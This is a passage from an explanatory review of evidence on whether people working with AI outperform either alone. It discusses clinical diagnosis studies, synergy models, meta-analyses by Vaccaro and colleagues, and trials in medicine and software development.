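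The colorectal result rests on by far the most data, but it depends on how one counts the AI's answers. Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, had 21 endoscopists diagnose 504 video clips of lesions, first without the AI's diagnosis and then, at least two weeks later, with it. The AI was a real device whose output changed rapidly from frame to frame. Its accuracy is 73% if one counts it as wrong whenever the endoscopist found its output uncertain or didn't notice it. When endoscopists did perceive an answer, it was right 85% of the time.

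A machine working alone could at least guess. Tossing a coin for each of the 1,498 uncertain or unnoticed outputs raises the AI's score to about 80%. Doing the same for the 212 cases that the assisted endoscopists left undecided brings the team to about 81%. The team's lead over the AI then shrinks from seven points to about one, and the AI is the better member of the pair. Some of the team's improvement may also come from the endoscopists seeing the clips a second time.

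### The dominance trap

Campagner and colleagues attribute the four failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI can lead people to correct it less, so that they miss the cases where it errs. The researchers call these "broken leg" cases, after an example by the psychologist Paul Meehl. A formula may predict very reliably that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should overrule it.

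The counts don't fit the part about erosion very well. In all four failures, clinicians kept their own answer about 85 to 91% of the time when only they were right, and 59 to 84% of the time when only the AI was right. People who had stopped correcting a dominant machine would mostly have switched to its answer in both situations.

A simpler explanation is that a better AI makes correction harder to get right. Suppose someone keeps their own answer in a fixed fraction q of all disagreements, without any idea which ones they are right about. Then

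Pr(101) = q × Pr(only the person right)

Pr(010) = q × Pr(only the AI right)

If a person can't tell when to rely on the AI and when to rely on their own judgement, human correction holds only if the person is more accurate than the AI, and algorithmic correction holds only if the AI is more accurate than the person. Synergy requires both, so this person never produces it, however much they trust the AI.

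To beat a more accurate AI, a person has to be more likely to keep a right answer than a wrong one, by a margin that depends on how far ahead the AI is. In the knee study, the radiologists had to be 284/223, or about 1.27, times as likely to keep a right answer as a wrong one, but they managed only 1.08. In the bleeding study, the AI had a bigger lead, and the clinicians needed a ratio of 2.1 but managed 1.3. The clinicians were better than the radiologists at telling when to keep an answer, but they fell further short of the ratio they needed.

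If an AI is right 99% of the time, a person is right 76% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, the required ratio is about 31. A person who insisted on every right answer would then have to give up about 97% of their wrong ones, and few people recognise their own mistakes that reliably.

The orthopaedists in the X-ray study came closest to keeping only their right answers. In 97 disagreements with the AI, they kept 90% of their right answers and 19% of their wrong ones. The endoscopists in the colorectal study came next, though their figures are based on far more disagreements. They kept 64% of their right answers when the AI was wrong or unclear, but only 23% of their wrong answers when it was right. Reverberi and colleagues attribute this to confidence. Without the AI, the endoscopists were right 64% of the time when their confidence was very low and 85% when it was very high.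 They also judged the AI's confidence by how steadily it showed the same diagnosis. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 89% of the time if it seemed very confident and 28% if it seemed very unsure.

Campagner and colleagues suggest training people on examples of the AI's mistakes and designing systems that show how reliable each answer is. Both should help people judge when to trust the AI, which the knee radiologists needed more than general encouragement to think for themselves.

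### What no rule can guarantee

The person need not make the final decision. A formula could weigh the two answers instead, but formulas face limits of their own.

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, studied errors of any size, not just right and wrong answers. They sort cases into regimes, such as clear and blurred images, and assume that the person and the algorithm each have a steady average error within a regime. The combined error in a regime is a weighted average of the two, with weight w on the person's error. They prove that synergy is impossible if one party is at least as good as the other in every regime, or if w is the same in every regime. The second result generalizes the argument about a fixed fraction q.

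When the algorithm is better on average, synergy occurs exactly when

(H − A) × E[w] < Cov(w, δₐ − δₕ)

Here H and A are the average errors of the person and the algorithm, E[w] is the average weight on the person, and δₐ and δₕ are the amounts by which the algorithm's and the person's errors in a regime exceed their own averages. The covariance on the right is large if the weight shifts towards the person in regimes where the algorithm does worse than usual relative to the person.

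In one example, doctors grade a disease from 0 to 5 and are off by 0.75 grades on average, while the algorithm is off by 0.5. The patients are split evenly between two regimes, and the doctor's grade has a weight of 0.25 in the first and 0.75 in the second.

| | Doctor's error in each regime | Algorithm's error in each regime | Combined average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar performance across regimes | 1.0 and 0.5 | 0.35 and 0.65 | 0.53 |
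| Varied performance across regimes | 1.15 and 0.35 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.45 |

The averages and weights are the same in both rows, but only in the second row do the two parties differ enough between regimes for the combination to beat the algorithm's 0.5. Even there, the doctors' error in the second regime rises from 0.35 to 0.46 once they use the algorithm. Donahue and colleagues show that a system with synergy always has at least one regime in which the combination does no better than the unaided person.

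These results assume that the combined error in each regime lies between the two separate errors. This rules out the most familiar way for two estimates to beat one, which is for their errors to cancel. For example, if the truth is 100, the AI estimates 90 and the person estimates 110, the average is exactly right. If the AI's estimates have a standard error of 10 and the person's 20, and the errors are uncorrelated, the best weighted average has a standard error of 8.9. This is true even if the AI is the better estimator on every kind of case and the weights never change. Yes-or-no answers can't be averaged in this way because there is no answer between yes and no.

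But the hybrid's advantage from cancelling errors shrinks as the AI improves. If the AI's typical error falls to 2 while the person's stays at 20, the best weighted average of their judgements has a typical error of 1.99.

The No Free Lunch theorem from Peng and colleagues, described earlier, shows that no fixed rule that really uses both parties' estimates is guaranteed to do at least as well as the less accurate party. Such a rule can still produce synergy in many situations, though not reliably in all of them, so Campagner and colleagues overstate the result when they describe it as showing that synergy is generally impossible for these rules.

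Peng and colleagues identify two ways to restore the guarantee. The first is for the person and the AI to err independently. Under Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, jurors who are each right more often than not, and who err independently, do better by majority vote than any of them does alone. Three such jurors who are each right 70% of the time reach the right verdict about 78% of the time. The second way is to learn from records of what the person and the AI answered and what turned out to be true. Peng and colleagues consider learning more promising, because nobody can guarantee that a person and an AI err independently.

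### When two parties make the same mistakes

*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) tested how independent human and machine judgements are. In the study, 145 people and five image-recognition networks sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, oven and boat. The researchers then estimated the correlation in confidence between two people, between two networks, and between a person and a network. It was about 0.7 for two people, between 0.65 and 0.75 for two networks, and only about 0.4 for a person and a network. Combining a person's judgement with a network's could therefore add more new information than combining two people's or two networks' judgements.

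Their model predicts when that advantage is big enough. Let a measure how clearly a party's confidence separates the right label from the wrong ones, compared with the noise in it, and let ρ be the correlation. The accuracy of a pair rises with a quantity r:

r(person and machine) = √[(aₕ² + aₘ² − 2ρaₕaₘ) / (1 − ρ²)]

r(two machines) = aₘ × √[2 / (1 + ρ)]

Assume the correlation is 0.4 for the mixed pair and 0.7 for the two machines. If the person and the machine are equally good (both a = 1), the mixed pair scores 1.20 and two machines score 1.08. If the machine is 1.5 times as good as the person (aₘ = 1.5), the mixed pair scores 1.56 and two machines score 1.63. Adding the person to one machine still raises the score from 1.5, but adding a second machine raises it more.

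Comparing a human-machine pair with a pair of machines is a harder test than synergy as defined so far, which compares the team with a single AI. It is also a fair way to compare the two routes, because a purely artificial system can use two models. Steyvers and colleagues found that the mixed pair beats both two people and two machines only within a fairly narrow band, where the person and the machine are about equally accurate. With no correlation between person and machine, the band would be wider but still limited.

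Their networks date from the 2010s, so 0.4 may not be the right figure for current models. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adapts the same approach to language models and also estimates the correlation from data.

When a human and an AI make different mistakes, combining their judgements can improve accuracy, but only if someone can tell which answer to take. In the knee study, the radiologists were right 73% of the time when the AI was wrong and 77% of the time when it was right, so their mistakes had very little to do with the AI's. The team still did worse than the AI. In the colorectal study, the corresponding figures were 52% and 86%, so the mistakes overlapped much more, yet the team did better than the AI.

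Confidence ratings help when combining two judgements. On the most distorted images, the pairs studied by Steyvers and colleagues were right 64% of the time when the model that combined their judgements used only the label each member chose. They were right 75% of the time when it also used both members' confidence and a record of the labels each tended to confuse.

Their theoretical analysis treats quantities such as a and ρ as known, as *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) points out. In practice someone has to estimate them, and uncertainty about them makes a gain harder to achieve. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that even a person who uses the AI's advice perfectly gains less from it when they are more expert or when the advice overlaps more with what they already know.

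### Merging answers and dividing work

Everything so far concerns merging, in which a person and an AI answer the same question to produce a single answer. Most work isn't like that. A lawyer may have an AI search 10,000 documents while she interviews a witness, and the case needs both results, so nobody has to choose between them. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* notes that when groups of people outperform their best member, it is often because they divide the work in complementary ways.

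*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that when there are several possible diagnoses, a team may settle on one that neither party first proposed. For example, a doctor suspects flu and the AI suggests pneumonia, but while comparing their reasons the doctor realises that it is a blood clot in the lung. The final decision is right even though both first answers were wrong, and neither party had to abandon an answer they shared. In such cases, the bound on the gain over the AI no longer holds.

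Dividing a task into parts can break the bound by a wide margin. Suppose the lawyer's case succeeds only if both parts of the work go well, and the parts succeed or fail independently.

| | Document search | Witness interview | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer alone | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| AI alone | 95% | 60% | 57% |
| AI searches, lawyer interviews | 95% | 90% | 85.5% |

If we treated the case as one question and the two parties' failures were unrelated, the lawyer would succeed and the AI would fail in about 19% of cases, so merging their judgements could add at most 19 points to the AI's score. Dividing the work adds 28.5 points. If one in twenty handovers between the parts fails, the team's score drops to about 81%, which is still far above either party alone.

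Dividing cases between a human and a machine doesn't have this advantage. If an AI reads the easy scans and sends the hard ones to a radiologist, each scan still gets its answer from only one of them, so the pair can improve on the AI alone only on scans that the AI would get wrong and the radiologist would get right.

When the lawyer and the AI divide the work, the effect of AI progress on the team's lead over the AI alone also depends on which task the AI improves at. If its document search becomes perfect, the team rises to 90% and the AI alone only to 60%, so the lead grows from 28.5 points to 30. If the AI instead becomes as good as the lawyer at interviewing witnesses, the AI alone reaches 85.5%, the same as the team.

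## What pooled experiments show about people working with AI

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone have carried out two meta-analyses, which statistically pool the results of many experiments and cover a much broader range of evidence than the seven clinical datasets. The first covers mostly older AI, and the second covers generative AI. In both, pairs of a person and an AI did better on average than the person alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone.

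### How they pooled the experiments

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Of the 5,126 papers they found, 74 met their criteria, which included testing the AI alone. These papers described 106 experiments and yielded 370 effects, because one experiment can produce several results, for example by testing an AI with and without explanations. The statistical model grouped effects from the same experiment, so that one with a dozen results didn't count as a dozen independent experiments.

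They calculated Hedges' g for each effect twice, once against the person alone and once against whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The second comparison sets the bar slightly too high when the two are equally good, because chance will put one of them ahead and they use the higher score. With 40 people per score, this error is less than 0.1, too small to explain the averages below.

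In *AutoAnalysis*, the second meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues left nearly all the work to AI agents. They started in June 2026 with 1,759 records from two databases and twelve earlier reviews. A search agent followed citations to and from every accepted paper, which brought in 15,495 records. A screening agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol read the titles and abstracts and kept 2,403. Another agent, running on GPT-6 Astra, looked for the full texts, accepted 420 papers and extracted the averages, standard deviations and numbers of participants. The agents repeat this on a schedule, so the results will change as new papers appear. The figures below are from 26 October 2026.

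An agent can overlook a paper or misread a table, so the researchers had a model from a different family, Claude Fable 5.1, recheck random samples of 30 papers. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-text decisions, and found no wrong average, standard deviation or sample size. But with only 30 papers checked, as many as one paper in ten could contain an error, and two models may misread a table the same way. The researchers also checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they describe as a sanity check rather than a formal reliability study.

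### The two averages

| | 2024, mostly older AI | *AutoAnalysis*, generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Experiments | 106 | 451 |
| Pair against the person alone | **+0.64** (0.53 to 0.74) | **+0.53** (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Effects behind that average | 370 | 1,955 |
| Pair against the better of the two | **−0.23** (−0.39 to −0.07) | **−0.35** (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Effects behind that average | 370 | 171 |

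The numbers in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, roughly the range of averages that fit the data. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.64 means the average pair scores higher than about 74% of people working alone.

The two sets have almost no papers in common, so the second is close to a replication, although the same researchers designed both. The −0.35 is much less secure than the +0.53 because it comes from only 54 experiments. When the researchers left out eight with unusual results, the average rose to −0.20, still clearly below zero. The 2024 average was steadier, staying between −0.28 and −0.19 whichever single effect, experiment or paper they removed.

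The gains over people alone may be somewhat overestimated. In both meta-analyses, smaller experiments reported larger gains, as would happen if researchers tended not to publish small experiments with disappointing results. Neither meta-analysis found clear evidence of this in the comparison with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

### Who was better alone

The 2024 average of −0.23 combines 121 effects in which the person was better than the AI with 249 in which the AI was better. In the first group, the pair beat both the person and the AI by 0.46 on average, while in the second it fell short of the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues note that the person made the final decision in over 95% of these systems, and suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This pattern also fits the arithmetic in the previous section, since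 the further ahead the AI is, the more selective a person has to be about overruling it.

Comparing the pair with the AI alone is the more direct way to compare the two routes, even when the person alone does better than both. In the supplement to the 2024 study, pairs beat the AI by 0.30 on average, with a confidence interval that just includes zero (−0.03 to 0.62). Weak AIs raised that average a lot. Pairs beat the AI by 2.20 where the person was stronger than the AI, but lost to it by 0.53 where the AI was stronger.

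These numbers also allow a rough check on whether a hybrid keeps the gains that AI makes. The AI's lead over the person equals the pair's lead over the person minus the pair's lead over the AI.

| | AI against the person | Pair against the person |
|---|---|---|
| Person stronger | −1.80 | +0.40 |
| AI stronger | +1.27 | +0.74 |
| Difference | 3.07 | 0.34 |

Relative to the people they worked with, the AIs in the second group performed about three standard deviations better than those in the first, but the pairs performed only a third of a standard deviation better. If hybrids benefited fully from improvements in AI, the pairs in the second group would have outperformed the person alone by at least 1.27 standard deviations, because they could have matched the AI by accepting all its answers.

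This compares different experiments on different tasks, and sorting them by whether the human or the AI did better exaggerates the gap between the AIs. A better test would give similar people a weak AI and a strong one for the same task. Still, the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that people automatically get the full benefit of a better AI.

Relative ability also mattered with generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, pairs beat people alone by a wide margin when the AI was stronger, but not when the person was stronger. Synergy requires a pair to beat its stronger member, so when that member is the person, a pair that barely improves on the person shows little synergy. The most encouraging 2024 result for hybrids, +0.46, may therefore be weaker with generative AI.

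### Decisions, creation and the apparent progress after 2021

The 2024 meta-analysis also found a difference between decision tasks, in which people choose among set options or give a number, and creation tasks, in which they write or make something. Compared with the better of the person or the AI working alone, pairs scored −0.27 on decision tasks and +0.19 on creation tasks. The creation figure is based on only 34 effects and could easily be zero, but the difference between the two figures is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks mix insight, which people are good at, with routine filling-in, which an AI can do at least as well as people can.

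Results also seemed to improve over time, from −0.56 for papers published in 2020 to +0.11 for those from 2023. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on overseeing AI systems, the 2024 analysis shows no overall effect in either direction when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023. Vaccaro and colleagues thought researchers might have become better at designing experiments that bring out synergy.

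A less flattering explanation is that the AI had a smaller lead over the person in the later experiments. The table sorts groups of effects from the supplement by this lead, calculated by the same subtraction as before.

| Group of effects | AI against the person | Pair against the person | Pair against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow (simpler) models | +0.90 | +0.58 | −0.59 |
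| Published in 2020 | +0.85 | +0.64 | −0.56 |
| Published in 2021 | +0.71 | +0.60 | −0.47 |
| Decision tasks | +0.43 | +0.65 | −0.27 |
| Published in 2023 | +0.14 | +0.81 | +0.11 |
| Deep-learning models | −0.01 | +0.60 | −0.02 |
| Published in 2022 | −0.24 | +0.58 | +0.01 |
| Creation tasks | −0.55 | +0.52 | +0.19 |

The AI's help was worth a fairly similar amount in every group, between 0.5 and 0.8. How far ahead the AI already was varied more, and the last column follows that closely. The groups overlap and the subtraction is approximate, but the table suggests that task type, year and kind of AI may largely be proxies for relative ability.

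The results for generative AI fit this explanation. The average in the newer experiments fell back to −0.35, when it should have kept rising if teamwork had really been improving since 2020. *AutoAnalysis* also found that the AI clearly outperformed people on decision tasks, while the two were closer on creation tasks. If AI pulls ahead on creation tasks as well, hybrids' apparent advantage there will probably shrink.

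### Dividing the task

In *AutoAnalysis*, experiments that divided a task between the person and the AI showed more augmentation (p = 0.005) and more synergy (p = 0.031) than experiments that did not. A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large by chance if there were no real difference.

The 2024 set contained only three experiments of this kind. Their four effects averaged +0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to +0.87. The average is weak evidence, but the individual cases in the supplement are informative.

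| Task | Person | AI | Together | How they divided it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing rehabilitation exercises | 75% | 87% | **93%** | Therapists told the AI which features mattered for the patient, and the AI made the assessment |
| Classifying images | 67% | 75% | **84%** | The AI kept the images it expected to do better on and gave the person the rest |
| Summarising posts (score out of 7) | 5.8 | 4.7 | 5.5 | The AI wrote a draft and the person edited it |

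In the first two experiments, the AI was better than the person and the pair beat the AI, which is the opposite of the usual pattern. The therapists supplied information that the AI lacked, and in the image task the AI estimated in advance whether it or the person would do better. Neither experiment required the person to decide, case by case, whether to overrule an answer from the AI. The third pair failed even though the person was better than the AI. Editing a mediocre draft apparently produced a worse summary than writing one from scratch.

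The two successes suggest, but don't establish, that a hybrid can stay ahead of a stronger AI for longer if the person doesn't make the final decision. In almost all the other experiments in the 2024 set, the person did make it, so they provide much less evidence about systems in which the AI decides and the person advises it.

The evidence from *AutoAnalysis* is broader but still exploratory. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many possible influences without correcting for the number of tests, and with enough tests, a few will have a p-value of 0.03 by chance. Researchers may also choose to divide tasks that are easy to divide. To find out whether the division itself helps, an experimenter would have to randomly assign people to work with the AI in different ways on the same task.

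### Most participants never found out when the AI was wrong

People can hardly learn when to trust an AI unless they find out which of its answers were right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis and found only 10 in which participants were told the correct answers during the main task. Those 10 papers supplied 98 of the 370 effects.

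The typical study gave people 30 cases in a single session, with no practice. An AI that is right 80% of the time would make about six mistakes over that session, and a participant who never sees the correct answers can't be sure which of the AI's answers were wrong.

Berger and colleagues then compared the pair with the better of the two in studies with and without feedback.

| | Without feedback | With feedback | Estimated difference |
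|---|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 | +0.12 | 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69) |
| Studies in which the AI explained its answers | −0.31 | +0.30 | 0.60 (0 to 0.94) |

(The estimated differences don't exactly match the gaps between the averages because the statistical model estimates them separately.)

In *AutoAnalysis*, explanations were associated with larger gains over the person alone, whereas the 2024 meta-analysis had found that they made no significant difference. Perhaps explanations help people who can check them against the right answer and mislead people who can't, and the two effects cancelled out in the 2024 analysis.

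The evidence for feedback is weaker than it looks from these numbers. Only 24 effects combined feedback with explanations, and in the supplement to the preprint, Berger and colleagues list just four studies that could have supplied them. One is the experiment by Bansal and colleagues that included law-school admission questions. None of the 74 papers compared people who got feedback with people who didn't. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis 12 times, each time adjusting for one of the factors that the 2024 study had considered, and the differences kept the same direction. They still say that causal conclusions should wait for experiments that vary feedback directly.

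However, the comparison may understate what people can learn. Most studies reported one average over all trials, which mixes the first cases, when participants knew nothing about the AI, with the last. In three studies with available trial-by-trial data, people learned to side with a better-performing AI, provided the task gave them useful signals.

Learning to side with a better AI helps, but it can only bring the pair up to the AI's level. To do better than the AI, people have to learn where it fails, and for that they need correct answers soon after they make their judgments. A radiologist may get a biopsy result within days, while a scientist choosing between research programmes might wait years, by which time the AI will have changed. Better training for people could therefore improve hybrids a lot in medicine and other fields with prompt feedback, but much less in the open-ended work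 that general capability also includes.

### From short experiments to general capability

Each experiment covers only a small piece of intellectual work, with its own participants and AI. Berger and colleagues found that all 370 effects in the 2024 set came from artificial laboratory or online settings where people did one task at a time, and that 332 came from single-session studies. No participant had to keep a project on course for a month or notice that the original question was the wrong one.

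Whether AI agents or human experts do better can depend on how much time they have. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison on research-engineering tasks from Stanford's 2025 AI Index. With two hours for each task, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts, but with 32 hours the experts scored twice as high as the agents. Agents can now work for much longer, so the point at which experts overtake them has probably moved, but a meta-analysis of half-hour sessions could easily miss a human advantage that appears only in long projects.

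Vaccaro and colleagues note that the 2024 analysis also excludes tasks that neither a person nor an AI can do alone, since it needed a score for each. If a hybrid could solve such tasks, that would be the best evidence for the hybrid route, but the analysis's averages would not show it.

Results also vary widely around the averages. In the 2024 set, about 98% of the variation in how the pair compared with the better of the person and the AI reflected real differences between experiments rather than sampling error. Where the AI was stronger, the estimated true effects had a mean of −0.53 and a standard deviation of about 1.1. If they follow a bell curve, nearly a third of them would be above zero, meaning that the pair beat the AI. A few extreme results may inflate that fraction, but the negative average doesn't rule out that a person can improve on an AI that is better than they are.

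The AI in these experiments is also out of date. Margondai and colleagues caution that the 2024 figures mostly describe simple classifiers that predate the best language models, and may not apply to current systems. *AutoAnalysis* is newer, but it includes only peer-reviewed papers, and experiments can take years to run and publish. One field experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues cite, on management consultants using GPT-4, took place in 2023 and appeared in a journal in 2026. The agents that read the papers therefore ran on much newer models than many of those studied in the papers.

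Newer AI more often outperforms the people it works with, so if the pattern by relative ability holds, experiments with current AI would show larger gains over people alone and less synergy. New ways of working together could offset this, such as using an agent that asks for help when it is stuck instead of a program that labels an image and waits for approval.

Hybrids usually beat the unaided person, which is the easiest of the three targets for a hybrid and the one on which the averages give the clearest evidence. The evidence on beating the machine alone is less clear, because few experiments with generative AI measured it. The most relevant results for general capability come from experiments where the AI was already stronger than the person, since a generally capable AI would match or beat people at nearly everything. In those experiments, pairs did worse on average than the AI alone.

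The averages provide almost no evidence about whether people working with AI can match the machine's speed and cost, because they mix completion time with accuracy and quality. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyzed time separately in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, but could pool only three studies. The average difference was 0.4 minutes, with a confidence interval extending more than four minutes either way. In studies that also tested the AI by itself, clinicians using it did not always perform better than the AI alone.

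## Trials in medicine, software and research

A pooled average can show that people made an AI's results worse, but not how. Individual trials give more detail, and some of the newer ones involve work that lasts hours or days. Some trials have no AI-alone arm, so they cannot test for synergy.

### Doctors and chatbots

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 through ChatGPT as well as their usual reference sources, while the rest had only those sources. For each case, the doctors named three possible diagnoses, gave the evidence for and against each, chose one and suggested what to do next. Graders scored the answers without knowing which doctors had used the AI.

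The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference of two points could easily be due to chance, so there was no clear augmentation. The researchers also ran the cases through GPT-4 alone three times, and its median score was 92%. The doctors who had GPT-4 scored 16 points lower than GPT-4 alone, so there was no synergy.

The doctors could have matched GPT-4 by copying out its answers. The prompts may explain part of the gap, because the researchers refined theirs before scoring GPT-4 alone, while the doctors wrote their own. Of the 50 doctors, 29 had used such chatbots rarely or never. Doctors may also trust themselves too much. The economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues found in an experiment that radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight. The radiologists who read the knee scans described earlier made the same mistake.

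*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested a more structured way of working, using the same cases and scoring scheme. Seventy doctors pasted each case into a customised version of GPT-4. In one group, the AI gave its opinion first. In the other, the doctor answered first, and the AI then gave its own view and a comparison criticising both.

| | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
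|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, doctor first | 75% | 82% | 87% |

(The abstract of the second study, a preprint, gives 90% for the AI alone instead of 87%.)

This is clear augmentation but not synergy. The AI's score comes from only 30 answers, and its lead over the doctors who used it could be chance. When the AI went first, doctors gained ten of the twelve points by which it led doctors working without it. In the earlier trial, they gained two of eighteen. A better way of working can apparently give doctors most of an AI's advantage, but neither trial gives any sign that the doctors added to it.

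The order of answers may also affect the AI. Everett and colleagues instructed it to assess each case before considering the doctor's answer, but the transcripts suggested that the doctor's answer influenced it anyway. An AI influenced in this way is less likely to catch the doctor's mistakes.

Less experienced people can gain far more. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 students, in which those with a language model found the right diagnosis 77.5% of the time and those without one 32.4%. In a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85% of the first group got the diagnosis and none of the second group did. The improvement is large, but the students who got this diagnosis were probably passing on the model's answer, since no student found it without the model.

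In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviewed research on doctors using AI and concluded that AI had improved their performance in detection tasks but not in open-ended diagnosis. The second conclusion rests only on the trial by Goh and colleagues, because Sánchez excluded preprints. The preprint by Everett and colleagues suggests the opposite, as does *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, which reports a trial with 92 doctors. Those who had GPT-4 scored higher on questions about how to treat a patient, many of which have no single right answer.

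Written cases also leave out much of a doctor's job. Somebody has already questioned the patient, ordered the tests and decided which findings to write down. The AI scored 92% for reasoning about evidence that people had collected and summarised, so Goh and colleagues warn against concluding that an AI should diagnose patients without a doctor.

### Pooling diagnoses by formula

The strongest evidence of synergy in medicine comes from a study in which the doctors and the AI did not interact. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) took 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses that physicians had entered on an online platform for 2,133 written cases. They asked five language models to each list the five most likely diagnoses, then used a formula to combine the physicians' and models' lists.

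A diagnosis earns 1 point for first place on a list, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. The formula weights these points by how accurate the list's source was on a separate set of cases, then adds up the weighted points for each diagnosis.

| | Weight | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1.5 | dengue (1.5 points) | malaria (0.75) |
| Doctor A | 1 | flu (1) | malaria (0.5) |
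| Doctor B | 1 | typhoid (1) | malaria (0.5) |

Malaria wins with 1.75 points, although nobody put it first.

Groups that mixed physicians and models did better than single physicians, groups of physicians, single models and, in a harder test, all five models combined. Adding a single physician improved every model's results, even though four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician.

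Zöller and colleagues attribute this to physicians and models making different mistakes. Depending on the model, the correct diagnosis was missing from its list in 34 to 54% of cases, and in about a third of those a single physician had listed it. When both were wrong, two models were more likely to give the same answer than a model and a physician were. The study's medical vocabulary contains more than 83,000 disorders, so correct answers coincide more often than wrong ones. Yes-or-no questions don't have this advantage, because any two wrong answers are the same.

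The result may not last as models improve. The five models include GPT-4 and Llama 2, which are now old. Physicians left out the right diagnosis in 49% of cases, so they and the models were fairly evenly matched, and Steyvers and colleagues predict that mixed pairs do best under that condition. The best of the five models gained least from a physician's help. Zöller and colleagues suggest that the weaknesses of language models may be inherent, in which case doctors would keep catching the models' mistakes, but they can't establish this by testing models from only one period.

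The platform's editors may also have favoured instructive cases over routine ones, so Zöller and colleagues regard the mixed groups' measured improvement as an upper limit on what a clinic could expect. They did not test what happens when a doctor sees the combined list and then makes the final decision. The doctor might unwisely overrule the list, as doctors in the chatbot trial did with GPT-4.

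### Dividing up the mammograms

The MASAI trial in Sweden measured patient outcomes after randomly assigning 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. With AI, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

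*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. According to Sánchez, radiologists did 44% fewer readings, roughly the reduction expected if one mammogram in eight went to two readers and the rest to one, instead of all going to two.

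The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, or from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the trial didn't establish the 12% reduction that headlines reported. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the trial met that standard.

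This large trial with real patients is good evidence of augmentation with less work. It can't show synergy because it had no AI-alone arm. A radiologist read every mammogram, so the results don't show how many cancers the software would have found on its own, or how many healthy women it would have recalled. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the breast radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez also points out that the trial covered one country, one AI system and fairly experienced radiologists.

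In some fields, screening can be done without a specialist. Sánchez cites a trial in which an autonomous system checked 900 people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist reading the images. Its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity was 90.7%. The trial tested a purely artificial system on one narrow task and did not compare it with a hybrid.

In colonoscopy, a doctor has to steer the camera, so software that marks suspicious spots on the screen can't do the examination by itself. In one trial with 685 patients, such software raised the share found to have an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. But general capability concerns intellectual work, and the need for a doctor to steer the camera is weak evidence about whether the doctor's judgement improves on the software's.

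### Developers who felt faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a well-known software trial that measured time instead of accuracy. Researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether AI was allowed. When it was, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

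Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Before starting, the developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted that it would cut it by nearly 40%.

Being allowed to use the AI slowed the developers by 19%, even though they were free to leave it unused on any task. They mistakenly believed it made them 20% faster, so they had no reason to stop using it.

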